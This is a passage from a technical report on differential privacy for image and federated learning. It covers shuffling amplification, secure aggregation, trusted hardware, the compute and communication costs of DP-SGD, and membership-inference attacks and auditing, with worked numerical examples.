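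Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2020), in *Hiding Among the Clones*, call these imitations clones. The other 59,999 phones will produce about 8,120 clones, roughly 4,060 of each kind. Chance typically moves the split between the two kinds by about 45. Anna's message adds one to either kind, so the server would have to detect a difference of one against random variation of about 45.

Their theorem turns this argument into a central guarantee. If n phones use a randomiser with local budget ε₀, the shuffled messages satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

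ε ≤ ln(1 + (e^ε₀ − 1)/(e^ε₀ + 1) · (8√(e^ε₀ · ln(4/δ))/√n + 8e^ε₀/n)),

as long as ε₀ is at most ln(n/(16 ln(2/δ))). For n = 60,000, ε₀ = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the fraction is 0.762 and the expression in the last brackets is 0.347, which gives ε ≈ 0.235. The table shows other local budgets for the same number of phones and the same δ.

| Local ε | Central ε after shuffling |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.09 |
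| 2 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.94 |
| 8 | no gain guaranteed |

The limit on ε₀ is about 5.6 here. Above it, phones imitate each other too rarely for the proof to work, and the paper's numerical tests suggest that shuffling stops helping around that point.

For simple counts, shuffling recovers most of the lost accuracy. Suppose the 60,000 phones report one bit each, and the server must meet a central ε of 0.235. If each phone had to meet that budget locally, randomised response would leave an error of about 1,040 people. With shuffling, the phones can use a local ε of 2, which reduces the error to about 104. A trusted curator's Laplace noise would add an error of only about 6. But if the phones are a random sample from a larger population in which 30% of people hold a 1, sampling alone causes an error of about 112, so the shuffled result is nearly as useful as the curator's for estimating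 the population.

The theorem also covers training in which the server updates the network after each message, as long as each person contributes only once, in a random order the server doesn't know.

### Where shuffling stops helping

Every phone has to use the same randomiser. Canonne gives the extreme example of a phone that adds its own identity number to its message. This can still satisfy local differential privacy, since the number doesn't depend on the phone's data, but shuffling then no longer hides which phone sent the message.

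Shuffling also cannot fix a method whose local guarantee is far weaker than its stated budget implies. LATENT's uploads have a worst-case ε of about 263,000, so almost no other phone would send a message that looks like Anna's. Methods that give each pixel its own budget have the same problem, because shuffling depends on the budget for the whole photograph.

Gaussian noise gives each phone's randomiser a failure probability δ₀, and the theorem adds slightly more than 2nδ₀ to the shuffled δ in the example. With 60,000 phones and δ₀ = 10⁻⁵, the added term exceeds 1, which makes the guarantee meaningless. Phones would need a δ₀ nearer 10⁻¹². *Analysis of Shuffling Beyond Pure Local Differential Privacy* (2026) instead analyses Gaussian-type noise directly and calculates its shuffled guarantee numerically.

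If 10% of the 60,000 phones reveal to the server what they sent, ε for the other 54,000 rises only from 0.235 to about 0.246. The shuffler sees who took part but cannot read the messages on its own. A dishonest shuffler can do more damage by giving the server the list of senders, in which case Anna's protection falls back to her local ε of 2, which is weaker but still meaningful.

### Tighter bounds and a flawed proof

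The closed formula overstates the privacy loss. Su, Cheng and Wang (2025) instead calculate a separate bound for each randomiser in *Decomposition-Based Optimal Bounds for Privacy Amplification via Shuffling*. They find the largest part of the message distribution that does not depend on a person's data, and count how many messages come from it. For the common randomisers they tested, ε was at least 10% lower than with earlier methods, and up to 50% lower when the local ε was large and there were few people. A 10% cut would lower an ε of 0.235 to about 0.21.

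They also constructed pairs of neighbouring datasets to measure the actual privacy loss under shuffling. The results came close to their bounds, so the bounds can't be tightened much for the randomisers they tested, which handle choices from a list and single bits. They could not establish the worst case for Laplace noise on a number between 0 and 1, and image features and gradients are harder still.

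An earlier improvement turned out to have a faulty proof. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2022), in *Stronger Privacy Amplification by Shuffling for Rényi and Approximate Differential Privacy*, tried to raise the chance that a phone produces a clone of a given kind from 1/(2e^ε₀) to 1/(e^ε₀ + 1), or from 6.8% to 11.9% at ε₀ = 2. Their clones were meant to imitate only the parts of Anna's message distribution that differ between v and v′.

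The proof needs a procedure that rebuilds the shuffled messages from the numbers of clones. The procedure mixed the common part of Anna's distribution with the leftover parts of other people's, so it had no way to determine which distribution to draw from. The corrected version of October 2023 keeps the general bound only for a restricted class of randomisers. Su and colleagues say the underlying problem remains unsolved and list five later papers that repeat the error. The 2020 theorem, which gives 0.235, is unaffected.

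The stronger formula still holds for one-bit randomised response, where Anna's distribution has no common part, and gives ε ≈ 0.18 in the example. *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* (2026) states what appears to be the same formula for every local randomiser, so readers should check which version a paper uses before relying on its privacy budget.

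### Adding up updates that the server cannot read

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the phones' updates without seeing any single update. *SoK* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026), a survey of methods that combine cryptography with differential privacy, describes the usual approach. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number called a mask, which one phone adds to its value and the other subtracts.

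Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla hold the numbers 12, 7 and 30, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 99 + 1 = 0. Anna and Ben share the mask 41, Anna and Carla share 85, and Ben and Carla share 23.

- Anna sends 12 + 41 + 85 = 138, which wraps to 38.
- Ben sends 7 − 41 + 23 = −11, which wraps to 89.
- Carla sends 30 − 85 − 23 = −78, which wraps to 22.

The server adds 38, 89 and 22 to get 149, which wraps to 49, the true total. Each message looks like a random number between 0 and 99, whatever value the phone holds. The phones can agree on the masks by exchanging public keys through the server, which cannot work out the masks from the messages it relays.

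Alternatively, each phone can split its number into random pieces and send one to each of several servers. Anna might split 12 into 55, 81 and 76, which add up to 212 and leave 12 when only the last two digits are kept. Each server adds the pieces it receives, and combining the servers' totals gives the overall sum. Anna's number stays hidden unless all three servers cooperate.

Neither approach protects the sum. A server that knew Ben's and Carla's numbers could subtract them from 49 and find Anna's. The sum therefore needs noise, and because nobody sees the individual messages, each phone can add just part of it.

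### A share of the noise from each phone

*DisAgg* (2026) calls this combination distributed differential privacy. Each phone adds a small share of the noise, and the shares add up to the amount a trusted curator would have used.

In the earlier example, 60,000 phones each have an update of a million numbers with length at most 1, and ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The sum needs Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.2 in every entry. When independent, equal shares of noise are added together, the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of shares. Each phone therefore adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.2/√60,000, or about 0.005, instead of the full 1.2 that local privacy would require. The noise in the average then has a length of 0.02, the same as with a trusted curator, compared with 4.9 for local Gaussian noise.

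The advantage also holds over 100 rounds of training, where local Gaussian noise had a length of 49 per round. With secure aggregation, the length is 0.2 if all 60,000 phones answer in every round, and 2 if a different 600 answer in each round.

This accuracy comes with weaker protection if the masks fail. The server would then see Anna's update with noise of only 0.005 per entry, which corresponds to an ε of about 85,000. Capano and colleagues also note that cryptography protects only against attackers with limited computing power. The guarantee therefore always has a δ above zero, although the amount this adds is negligible for normal key sizes.

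### Dishonest phones and phones that drop out

A dishonest phone can send the server the noise it added, and the server can subtract it. If t of N parties are dishonest, either the remaining parties accept weaker privacy, by a factor of 1 − t/N, or everyone adds more noise in advance (Fu and Wang, 2026, *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy*).

The table applies this to the 60,000 phones. The factor applies to the variance of the noise, so its standard deviation falls more slowly.

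| Phones whose noise is missing | ε of the sum for the others |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| 10% | about 8.5 |
| 50% | about 12 |
| All except Anna's | about 85,000 |

Anna needs many of the phones to be honest, though she doesn't need to trust any particular one. A server that could invent thousands of fake phones would defeat the protection, so someone has to check that the participants are real.

Phones that lose their connection cause a similar loss of noise, because their shares never arrive. Designers can allow for this by sizing each phone's share for the smallest group they will accept. If they require at least 48,000 of the 60,000 phones, the noise is 12% larger than necessary when none drop out. If fewer than 48,000 respond, the server has to abandon the round.

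Dropouts also stop the masks from cancelling. If Ben's phone disappears after Anna has added the mask they share, that mask stays in the total and makes it meaningless. Practical protocols therefore have each phone split the secrets behind its masks among the other phones beforehand. If Ben's phone drops out and enough phones remain, they can combine their pieces so that the server can remove his masks. The protocol must never let the server recover the masks of a phone whose message it has already received, because the server could then read that phone's update.

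### Why the noise has to consist of whole numbers

Masks work on whole numbers in a fixed range, because a mask hides a value completely only if every possible sum of the two is equally likely. Phones therefore multiply their updates by a large constant and round them before adding masks.

The noise has to fit the same grid, and the privacy proof has to cover the distribution of its sum. Ordinary Gaussian noise is continuous, and the sum of thousands of rounded draws doesn't have exactly the same distribution as one large rounded draw. Researchers therefore use noise defined on whole numbers. The discrete Gaussian is a bell curve restricted to whole numbers. Skellam noise is the difference between two independent random counts, and the sum of independent Skellam draws also follows a Skellam distribution.

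Fu and Wang found a flaw in six published systems in which servers jointly draw one noise value. None of the servers sees the value, so none can subtract a share of it. These systems first draw standard noise on a grid and then multiply it by a scale. With a scale of 3, the noise is always a multiple of 3 steps. A true total of 100 steps can then produce outputs such as 97, 100, 103 or 106, while a true total of 101 can produce 98, 101, 104 or 107, so anyone who sees 106 knows that the total was not 101.

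They attacked two of these systems, Orchard and DP-BREM⁺, and identified the right dataset almost every time when the scale was at least 2. More noise made the attack easier, so systems that aimed for stronger privacy provided less. They fix this by drawing a whole number directly from a discrete distribution with the larger scale, which can produce every point on the grid.

### Trusted hardware

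Some processors can run a program in an isolated area, called an enclave, whose memory the computer's owner cannot read. A phone maker could run the central training procedure inside one. Before sending anything, Anna's phone would request proof of which program the enclave is running. The chip would sign its reply with a key that the chip's manufacturer built in. The phone would check the signature, encrypt the photograph so that only that program could read it, and upload it. The enclave would then clip the gradients, add the noise and release only the trained network.

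The noise is the same as with a trusted curator, and the random batches can also stay secret. Here Anna needs the chip to have no exploitable flaw, the manufacturer to protect its signing keys, and the program to work as described, but she doesn't need other phones to be honest. Outsiders can check the program only if its code is public.

An operator who cannot read the enclave's memory may still see which parts of memory it uses and when. If a program looks up a different address for each diagnosis, the addresses can reveal the diagnosis. Oblivious programs avoid this by making their memory use independent of the data. Trusted hardware can also do the shuffler's job. *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy* studies this arrangement for counting how many people hold each value.

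A compromised enclave is the worst of the three cases because Anna's phone adds no noise. Whoever controls the enclave sees her photograph, and no finite ε limits what they learn.

### What remains if the trust fails

The next table compares the options under the same conditions. In each row, 60,000 phones each send one update of a million numbers, and the privacy budget for what the server or the public is meant to see is ε = 0.94 with δ at most 10⁻⁶. The average update has a length of at most 1.

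| Method | Length of the noise | Whom Anna must trust | Anna's ε if that trust fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local noise (PrivUnit) | 11 | Nobody beyond her own phone | 0.94 |
| Shuffling (PrivUnit with local ε = 5) | 2.2 | The shuffler | 5 |
| Secure aggregation with noise shares | 0.15 | The cryptography and enough other phones | about 1,700 |
| Trusted hardware | 0.15 | The chip maker and the program | no limit |

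Shuffling cuts the noise by a factor of five, but the noise vector is still about 15 times as long as with the other two aids. The gap in accuracy from central privacy is small for one-bit counts but not for large networks. Protocols in which each device sends several messages can get closer to central accuracy, but Feldman and colleagues note that shuffled protocols need not satisfy local differential privacy. Anna could then lose the protection she would otherwise still have if the shuffler cheated.

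One way to combine the options is for phones to add somewhat more noise than secure aggregation requires, so that a failure of the masks would reveal less. But reducing the fallback epsilon from 1,700 to about 5 would take nearly as much noise as the local method, so a modest addition offers little formal protection.

### Accuracy in experiments

Published comparisons also show a gain from shuffling, but they give less information about its size. In *IntraShuffler* (2026), which mixes individual parameters as well as whole updates, two image networks trained on CIFAR-10 were more accurate with shuffling than with ordinary differentially private federated learning. Mixing the parameters separately barely reduced accuracy compared with standard shuffling, and it made attacks that infer information from the updates less successful.

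Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine (2026), in *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation*, have each device add Laplace noise and then split its update among several servers. They report much higher accuracy than with local noise alone. Hiding the individual updates doesn't remove any noise, so the higher accuracy has to come from adding less noise. The comparison is fair only if the privacy budgets for both methods describe what the same server can see.

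In the farm experiments by Lei and colleagues, adding noise once inside protected hardware gave a much better model on the plant images than adding it at each site, even with a tenth of the ε. Noise shares under secure aggregation could match that result, since they put the same amount of noise into the sum. The model trained with protected hardware was still clearly worse than one trained without noise, so central privacy still reduces model quality even when the operator doesn't have to be trusted.

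Small groups also limit the privacy these methods can guarantee. Wei and colleagues list earlier experiments that combine secure aggregation with discrete noise to protect all of a client's data. Most use an ε between 2 and 10. One experiment with 3,400 clients uses a δ of 1/3,400, which is too high for a serious guarantee.

### What Google and Apple use

Google trains next-word prediction for Gboard, its phone keyboard, by adding up masked, noisy updates from people's phones, according to Capano and colleagues. This is the clearest example of a company training a neural network with both masking and noise, although the network does not classify images.

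Since iOS 17, Apple has combined differential privacy with Prio, a protocol that splits each report among servers, to collect statistics on the tags and locations of people's photographs, as Fu and Wang describe. The results support the Memories and Places features in its photo app. Apple and Google also used shuffling in the analytics system they built for their Covid-19 exposure notifications, according to Su and colleagues.

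Companies had good reason to look beyond purely local methods. Capano and colleagues cite an earlier Google system that collected usage data with local noise and, despite billions of reports, failed to detect a signal shared by a million users.

Users need more than a technique's name to judge how well it protects them. They need to know ε, whether the guarantee covers one photograph or everything on the phone, and how often the privacy budget renews, which was the weakness of Apple's first local deployment.

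## What does each approach cost in computing and communication?

Sending raw data to a trusted curator requires almost no computing or communication from a phone, because the curator does all the training. Local methods that send one randomised image also require little of the phone. Federated training requires the most, because the phone has to compute updates itself and upload as many numbers as the network has trainable weights, often many times.

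### One upload per image

Under LATENT, the device runs the convolutional layers once, turns the features into bits and flips some of them. Arachchige and colleagues found that this took 0.1655 seconds for an MNIST image and 0.0374 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image on a 2017 MacBook Pro. The shorter CIFAR-10 time is surprising, because both images produce 92,160 bits and the enlarged CIFAR-10 photograph takes more work to filter. They do not explain the difference, but the MNIST figure may include some start-up time. They used a laptop because they assumed a general-purpose computer would gather data from several sensors, so the timings don't show how long a small sensor would take.

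The randomised image's 92,160 bits take up 11,520 bytes. That is about 15 times the size of a raw MNIST image (784 bytes, at one byte per pixel) and almost four times the size of a raw CIFAR-10 photograph (3,072 bytes). If the device also sends the three altered copies that LATENT's CIFAR-10 training used, the upload grows to 46,080 bytes, or 15 times the size of the original photograph.

Compression can't shrink the string much, because random noise has no pattern. If the phone flips a bit one time in eight, sending that bit takes at least 0.54 bits on average, even with perfect compression. Under ordinary randomised response at ε = 0.5, every bit is nearly a coin toss, so compression would save almost nothing.

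Other local methods differ widely in how much data they send. LDP-Slicing, which randomises the bits of each pixel, produces an ordinary image of the same size as the original. DCTDP, which adds noise to frequency values, needs 63 times as much storage as a standard image. Cao and colleagues report that LDP-Slicing takes an average of 5.5 milliseconds per 112 by 112 pixel image on an Apple M4 chip, compared with 68 milliseconds for MinusFace, a face-recognition method without a formal privacy guarantee.

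### What LATENT costs the server

LATENT's server trains no convolutional layers, but the long bit strings make its first fully connected layer much larger. The CIFAR-10 baseline feeds 2,304 features into 512 neurons, which takes about 1.2 million weights. Feeding 92,160 bits into the same number of neurons takes 47 million weights, 40 times as many.

One pass through the data takes about nine times as many multiplications with LATENT as with ordinary training. The baseline network, including its convolutions, needs roughly 21 million multiplications to classify one photograph, while LATENT's first server layer alone needs 47 million. LATENT also trains on 200,000 images instead of 50,000. A modern graphics processor (GPU) can still handle this easily.

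These figures describe LATENT as published, with its invalid privacy guarantee. With ordinary randomised response at ε = 0.5, the server would need about 34 billion pictures of each digit, which would take up about 3.9 million gigabytes in total. The main drawback of a valid local method at this privacy budget is the number of people it needs.

### Why DP-SGD needs more memory and time

Ordinary training needs only the sum of the gradients in a batch, which a GPU can compute in one large matrix multiplication without storing the separate gradients. DP-SGD has to clip each example's gradient before adding it to the sum, so the simplest implementation stores a full gradient for every example.

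Rodriguez Beltran, Tobaben and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning*, found that a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory could process 268 images at once when training ViT-Base, a medium-sized image classifier, without privacy, but only 35 with Opacus, the most widely used DP-SGD software. ViT-Base has 86.6 million weights, so one gradient takes about 346 megabytes at four bytes per weight, and separate gradients for 268 images would take 93 gigabytes.

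They also timed each stage of training on batches of the same size:

| Stage | No privacy | DP-SGD with Opacus |
|---|---|---|
| Computing the network's output | 81 ms | 102 ms |
| Computing the gradients | 164 ms | 681 ms |
| Clipping and summing | – | 27 ms |
| Updating the weights | 38 ms | 100 ms |

Opacus was 2.6 to 3.2 times slower than non-private training for Vision Transformers and 4 to 8 times slower for ResNets, an older type of image network. Computing the gradients accounted for more than four fifths of the extra time. Widening layers slowed Opacus much more than adding layers did.

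Private training also tends to need larger batches and more passes through the data to reach good accuracy. The batches in these tests averaged 25,000 images, too many to fit in memory, so the software processed them in small groups and added up the results. Splitting the batches doesn't change the privacy guarantee, because the software adds the noise to the total.

### How newer software reduces the cost

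Clipping requires only the length of each example's gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and there is a faster way to calculate it. In a simple fully connected layer, each entry of an example's gradient is one input value multiplied by one error signal, so the gradient's length equals the length of the input vector times the length of the error vector. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the computer can work from 2,000 numbers instead of a million.

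Ghost clipping is based on this trick. It first finds the length of each example's gradient. If the length exceeds the clipping limit C, it multiplies that example's error by C divided by the length. An ordinary gradient pass for the whole batch then gives the sum of the clipped gradients. In tests by Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues, ghost clipping fitted 257 images at once on the same GPU and roughly halved the computing needed for private training. It requires a second gradient pass, but a variant called Book Keeping avoids this by reusing intermediate results.

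Their own implementation was only about 1.2 times slower than non-private training, although it ran in JAX and the non-private baseline ran in a different software framework. DP-SGD's privacy accounting usually assumes random batches of varying size, and JAX has to recompile the program whenever the size changes. They avoided this by processing full groups of images and discarding the gradients of any extra ones. Some faster implementations instead shuffle the data into fixed-size batches, which may give weaker privacy than claimed.

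Ghost clipping needs a lot of memory for long text because it compares all pairs of tokens in a sequence. With 4,096 tokens, it stores about 34 million numbers per sequence, twice as many as the gradient of the largest layer in Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the gradient's length from 32 random projections, which cut peak memory by 15 to 40%, depending on the layer.

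The estimate is sometimes too low, which can leave a gradient longer than the limit, so the method needs slightly more noise. At ε = 0.7, the noise multiplier rose from 4.07 to 4.35. Accuracy on a news classification task was 64% with the estimate and 67% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reduced the cost in *FlashDP* by reorganising how the GPU moves data, so that it computes each gradient only once and never stores it in main memory. The next table shows how fast private training ran in their tests and in those by Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues.

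| Software | Network | Speed compared with non-private training |
|---|---|---|
| Opacus | ResNets | 13–25% |
| Opacus | Vision Transformers | 32–38% |
| Masked batches in JAX | Vision Transformer | about 83% |
| Opacus | GPT-2 | 32–69% |
| Ghost clipping | GPT-2 | 20–66% |
| FlashDP | GPT-2 | 64–89% |
| FlashDP | Llama-13B | 90% |

The GPT-2 and Llama rows all use per-layer clipping, which is faster than clipping the whole gradient. The noise must then be scaled to the combined clipping limits of all the layers, so these rows compare speed, not accuracy at the same noise level. Ghost clipping was slower than Opacus on the smallest GPT-2 model, probably because of the 1,024-token sequences.

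Training a large model privately still takes considerable computation. Google trained its private language model on 2,048 of its own AI chips. According to *VaultGemma*, each core processed four sequences at a time, and the system combined 64 such steps into each of its 100,000 updates, so an update could include up to 524,288 sequences. Google also shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to save computation and allow larger batches.

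### Federated training: rounds times update size

A federated update contains one number, normally four bytes, for each weight the device trains. A network with a million weights therefore requires a 4-megabyte download and a 4-megabyte upload in every round. A phone that takes part in 100 rounds uploads 400 megabytes, about 35,000 times as much as one LATENT string.

Adding local noise doesn't change the size of the update, but it can change how often each phone should send one. With Gaussian noise, having a different 600 phones answer in each of 100 rounds works as well as having all 60,000 answer in every round, and it cuts the total upload from 24,000 gigabytes to 240.

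Training fewer weights also reduces traffic. In the earlier low-rank adaptation example, the upload for one weight matrix falls from 4.2 megabytes to 131 kilobytes per round.

*SecFD-FL* (2026), a system that predicts demand for electric-vehicle charging, reports the total communication for a small network. The network's 46,860 weights take 183 kilobytes. Five clients each download and upload them in each of 50 rounds, for a total of 89.4 megabytes.

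### What secure aggregation adds

Masks add very little computation or communication when the same few clients take part throughout. In *SecFD-FL*, generating them took each client 10.4 milliseconds per round, less than 0.1% of the training time. Masking doesn't make the numbers longer, and each pair of clients exchanges a 64-byte secret only once, for a total of 640 bytes across all ten pairs.

This doesn't scale directly to many phones. If each of 60,000 phones had to exchange 64 bytes with every other phone, the secrets alone would take 3.8 megabytes per phone, nearly as much as an update with a million weights. Protocols for many phones therefore pair each phone with only a small group. In one design that *Fluent* (2024) describes, the number of key agreements per phone grows with the logarithm of the number of phones, which keeps it below 100 for 60,000 phones.

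These protocols also need several rounds of messages for each sum, and a phone can drop out during any of them. *Fluent* counts six rounds for that design and three for another, Flamingo. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) extends Flamingo by applying extra masks to some entries. With 256 clients and a tenth of the entries masked this way, a user who also helped remove the masks needed about 1.6 seconds of additional computation. Downloading the model or uploading the update took much longer.

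Avoiding the extra exchanges takes more bandwidth. *One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (2025) lets a client send everything in a single message, but a list of 65,536 numbers grows from about 0.52 megabytes to 6.3, or 12 times its original size. The message doesn't grow as more clients join.

The other approach splits each update among several servers. A phone sends one share to each server, so three servers triple the upload. Wei and colleagues, who use this approach, report that its resource use grows in proportion to the number of participants.

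The table compares upload sizes, assuming four bytes per number and, for federated training, a network with a million weights. The last row uses the 96 bytes per number from the one-shot experiment.

| Approach | Upload per phone in one round | Upload per phone over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Raw CIFAR-10 photograph to a trusted curator | 3 kB | sent once |
| LDP-Slicing, same photograph | 3 kB | sent once |
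| LATENT, same photograph | 12 kB | sent once |
| Federated, with or without local noise | 4 MB | 400 MB |
| Federated, with pairwise masks | slightly over 4 MB | slightly over 400 MB |
| Federated, split among three servers | 12 MB | 1.2 GB |
| Federated, one-shot encrypted message | 96 MB | 9.6 GB |

### Randomised data can be used again

Once a phone has sent a randomised image, the server can train any number of networks on it without further privacy loss, by the post-processing rule. It can also try different settings, or train a better type of network years later.

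Under DP-SGD, every training run on the same data uses some of the privacy budget. Suppose a curator has a total budget of ε = 8 for CIFAR-10 and wants to try eight settings. If the budgets add up, each run gets ε = 1. DeepMind's networks reached 56.4% accuracy at ε = 1 and 81.4% at ε = 8. Tighter accounting would allow roughly ε = 2.4 per run, but accuracy would still be below the 69.2% reported for ε = 3. The curator can avoid most of this loss by choosing the settings on similar public data.

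Large models can require many trial runs. For *VaultGemma*, engineers trained seven models with different learning rates for each configuration they studied. The stated ε of 2 covers the final run, and a full accounting would also have to include the trial runs if they used the same private data.

Testing all 972 combinations of settings for MNIST with tenfold cross-validation would take 9,720 training runs. In LATENT, these runs could have used the randomised strings without adding to ε, but Arachchige and colleagues tuned on unrandomised features instead.

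However, more training on the same uploads can't average out their noise, because the noise is the same each time. The server also can't improve the convolutional filters after the phones have used them, because new features would require a new upload and more privacy budget. Randomised gradients are even harder to reuse, since each one was computed for the version of the network that the phone received.

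### Are central methods too demanding to be practical?

Arachchige and colleagues argue that central methods are impractical for deep learning partly because they need a lot of computing power. They point out that people may not trust a server to run the algorithm, while a personal computer may have trouble running it.

Computing power is a weak argument against central training, because the curator runs DP-SGD and a person who contributes a photograph only has to upload it. LATENT also needs a server to train a network, and its researchers ran their experiments on a computing cluster with GPUs. Their laptop timings cover only the device's share of the work, so they can't be compared with the cost of a complete DP-SGD run.

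The extra computation can still matter to a small curator. A hospital with one GPU might wait three days for a run that would take one day without privacy, or find that a large network doesn't fit in memory. This was a bigger concern in 2019, before ghost clipping and faster implementations. With current software, the same run might take about 29 hours with privacy.

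## How do the two approaches withstand attacks?

Only the local approach protects people from the server, but it lets a few dishonest participants distort the result much more than they could under a trusted curator. Some of the best-known attack experiments are hard to interpret because they used very large privacy budgets or randomisers that don't meet their stated budget.

### What ε guarantees against membership inference

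In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a network only on scans of cancer patients, an attacker who learned that Anna's scan was among them would learn that she has cancer. These attacks often work because networks tend to be more confident about images they trained on than about new ones.

Differential privacy limits every such attack, including ones not yet invented. Suppose an attacker labels someone a member of the training data whenever the network falls in some set of outcomes. By the definition of differential privacy, the probability that the attacker labels a member this way is at most e^ε times the probability for a non-member, plus δ. If membership and non-membership are equally likely and we ignore δ, as the table does, the attacker's accuracy is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

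| ε | Highest possible accuracy | Most members caught while wrongly accusing 1% of non-members |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

The last column shows the largest share of members an attacker can identify while wrongly flagging few non-members. At ε = 2, such an attacker misses more than nine members out of ten. At ε = 8, only experiments can show how well real attackers do.

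### Local and central training under the same attack

Bernau, Grassal and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Differentially Private Deep Learning with Membership Inference*, ran two membership inference attacks on networks trained both ways. For central training, they added noise to the gradients and set δ to one over the number of training records. For local training, they randomised every entry of every record, using randomised response for yes/no entries and Laplace noise for pixels. One attack used only the network's predictions. The other also used its weights and gradients, and assumed that the attacker already knew half of the training records.

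The attacks were scored by AUC, where 50% is no better than random guessing. The table shows the privacy budgets at which the attacks fell to about that level. A fifth dataset contained artificial shopping baskets whose training and test records followed different patterns.

| Dataset | Training records | Local ε per record | Central ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital stays | 10,000 | 6,382 | 0.3–0.9 |
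| Shopping baskets | 8,000 | 60 | 0.3–0.4 |
| Researchers' collaboration networks | 2,500 | 2,000 | 1.7 |
| Photographs of faces | 368–720 | 6,250 | 1.5–2.1 |

At similar ε, central training was far more accurate. On the shopping baskets, sorted into ten customer groups, the central network classified 95% of its training records correctly at ε = 88 and 91% at ε = 4.6. The local network reached 44% at ε = 60.

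At equal measured leakage, the two approaches had similar accuracy, and neither was consistently better. Local training was more accurate on the shopping-basket data with ten or twenty customer groups, and central training was more accurate on the face data. When the attack on the face networks did no better than chance, the central network had lost about two thirds of its accuracy advantage over guessing, and the local network had lost about nine tenths.

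Bernau and colleagues conclude that local differential privacy is a sound alternative to central differential privacy, and that ε alone is a poor way to compare them. This conclusion holds only for attackers who see the finished network, because the attacks they tested never use the randomised records, which a real server would hold. In the hospital data at ε = 6,382, each of the 6,382 entries has a budget of 1, so 73% of them stay correct. If the server had two candidate records that differed in 100 entries, it could choose the one closer to the randomised record and be wrong less than once in 100,000 attempts. People would have almost no protection from the server, and that protection is the main reason to use local noise.

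A failed attack doesn't prove that the data are safe. A central ε of 0.3 also limits future attacks, while a local ε of 60 limits no attack in practice. The ε of 6,250 for a whole photograph of a face is probably too high, because the researchers' formula sets the noise for 250 pixels changing at once. That gives an ε of about 25, which is still too large to be a useful guarantee.

### A server that alters the network

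In federated learning, the server both reads clients' messages and chooses the weights it sends them. Nguyen and colleagues built an attack in which the server changes a few of these weights so that a client's update reveals whether a target record was in the client's data.

The attack relies on a common type of neuron that outputs zero, and whose weights receive no gradient, when its weighted sum is negative. The server trains one such neuron to respond only to the target record. If the client's update contains a gradient for that neuron, the target was probably in the batch. A single layer can't separate one record from all the others on every side, so the server uses a neuron in the second fully connected layer, fed by 1,000 altered neurons in the first.

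Local noise makes this attack harder because the client computes its update from a randomised version of the target. But the server knows the randomiser, so it can produce many randomised copies of the target and train a neuron to respond to all of them. The attack takes one round and is hard to detect because the altered weights have much the same distribution as ordinary ones.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the attack on batches of 100 CIFAR-10, 64 ImageNet or 20 celebrity photographs. The target was in the batch half the time. The table compares the attack's success rate with the highest rate possible if the stated ε were correct.

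| Randomiser | Stated ε | Attack success | Limit if the stated ε were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | nearly 100% | 100% |
| BitRand | 3–4 | at least 58–67%, depending on the dataset | 95–98% |
| BitRand | 5 | at least 77% | 99.3% |
| BitRand | 9 | about 99% | 99.99% |
| OME | 1 | about 90% or more | 73% |

A success rate of 90% requires an ε of at least ln 9, or about 2.2, so the attack confirms that OME breaks its stated budget of 1. Success rates against BitRand stay below the limits, but its true worst-case budget is in the thousands. Neither result shows what a dishonest server could do against a valid mechanism with a small ε. If ε = 0.5 covered the whole record, the server would be right at most 62% of the time, however it altered the network. But clients often take both the randomiser and ε from the server, so a dishonest server could also supply an invalid randomiser.

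Nguyen and colleagues also argue that noise on the gradients would not stop the attack, because the server could repeat it and average the noise away. With eight altered neurons and ε = 7.5 per round, they estimate that ten rounds would be enough. But by simple composition, ten rounds use a total budget of 75, and a client that limited its total to 7.5 would stop after the first round. Using more neurons also helps the server only if the client doesn't clip its whole gradient, because clipping makes the neurons share a limited total length, which weakens each one's signal.

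### Testing a stated budget by experiment

Auditing uses attacks to estimate a mechanism's true ε. The auditor runs the mechanism many times on two inputs, v and v′, and lets an attacker guess which one produced each message. Suppose the attacker answers "v" for 80% of the messages from v and 10% of those from v′. The ratio of these rates is 8, so ε must be at least ln 8, or about 2.1. Auditors use confidence intervals to account for chance.

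If this lower bound exceeds the stated ε, the audit is evidence that the mechanism violates its guarantee, as *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) explains. A bound below the stated ε does not prove that the guarantee holds, since a better attack might yield a higher bound. Audits are useful because, as *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) points out, both the mathematical analysis and the software can contain errors.

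Arcolezi and Gambs (2024), in *Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols*, audited eight common local methods for reporting one choice from a list, with a million trials each. At a stated ε of 2, they measured very close to 2 for ordinary randomised response, at least 1 for most of the other methods, and about 0.5 for the lowest. The lowest-scoring method first compresses the list to a single bit, so an attacker who reads the message perfectly still has half of the options to choose from. The gap between measured and stated ε generally widened as the list grew. This could mean that these methods protect people better than ε suggests, or that the attacks used in the audit were not the strongest possible.

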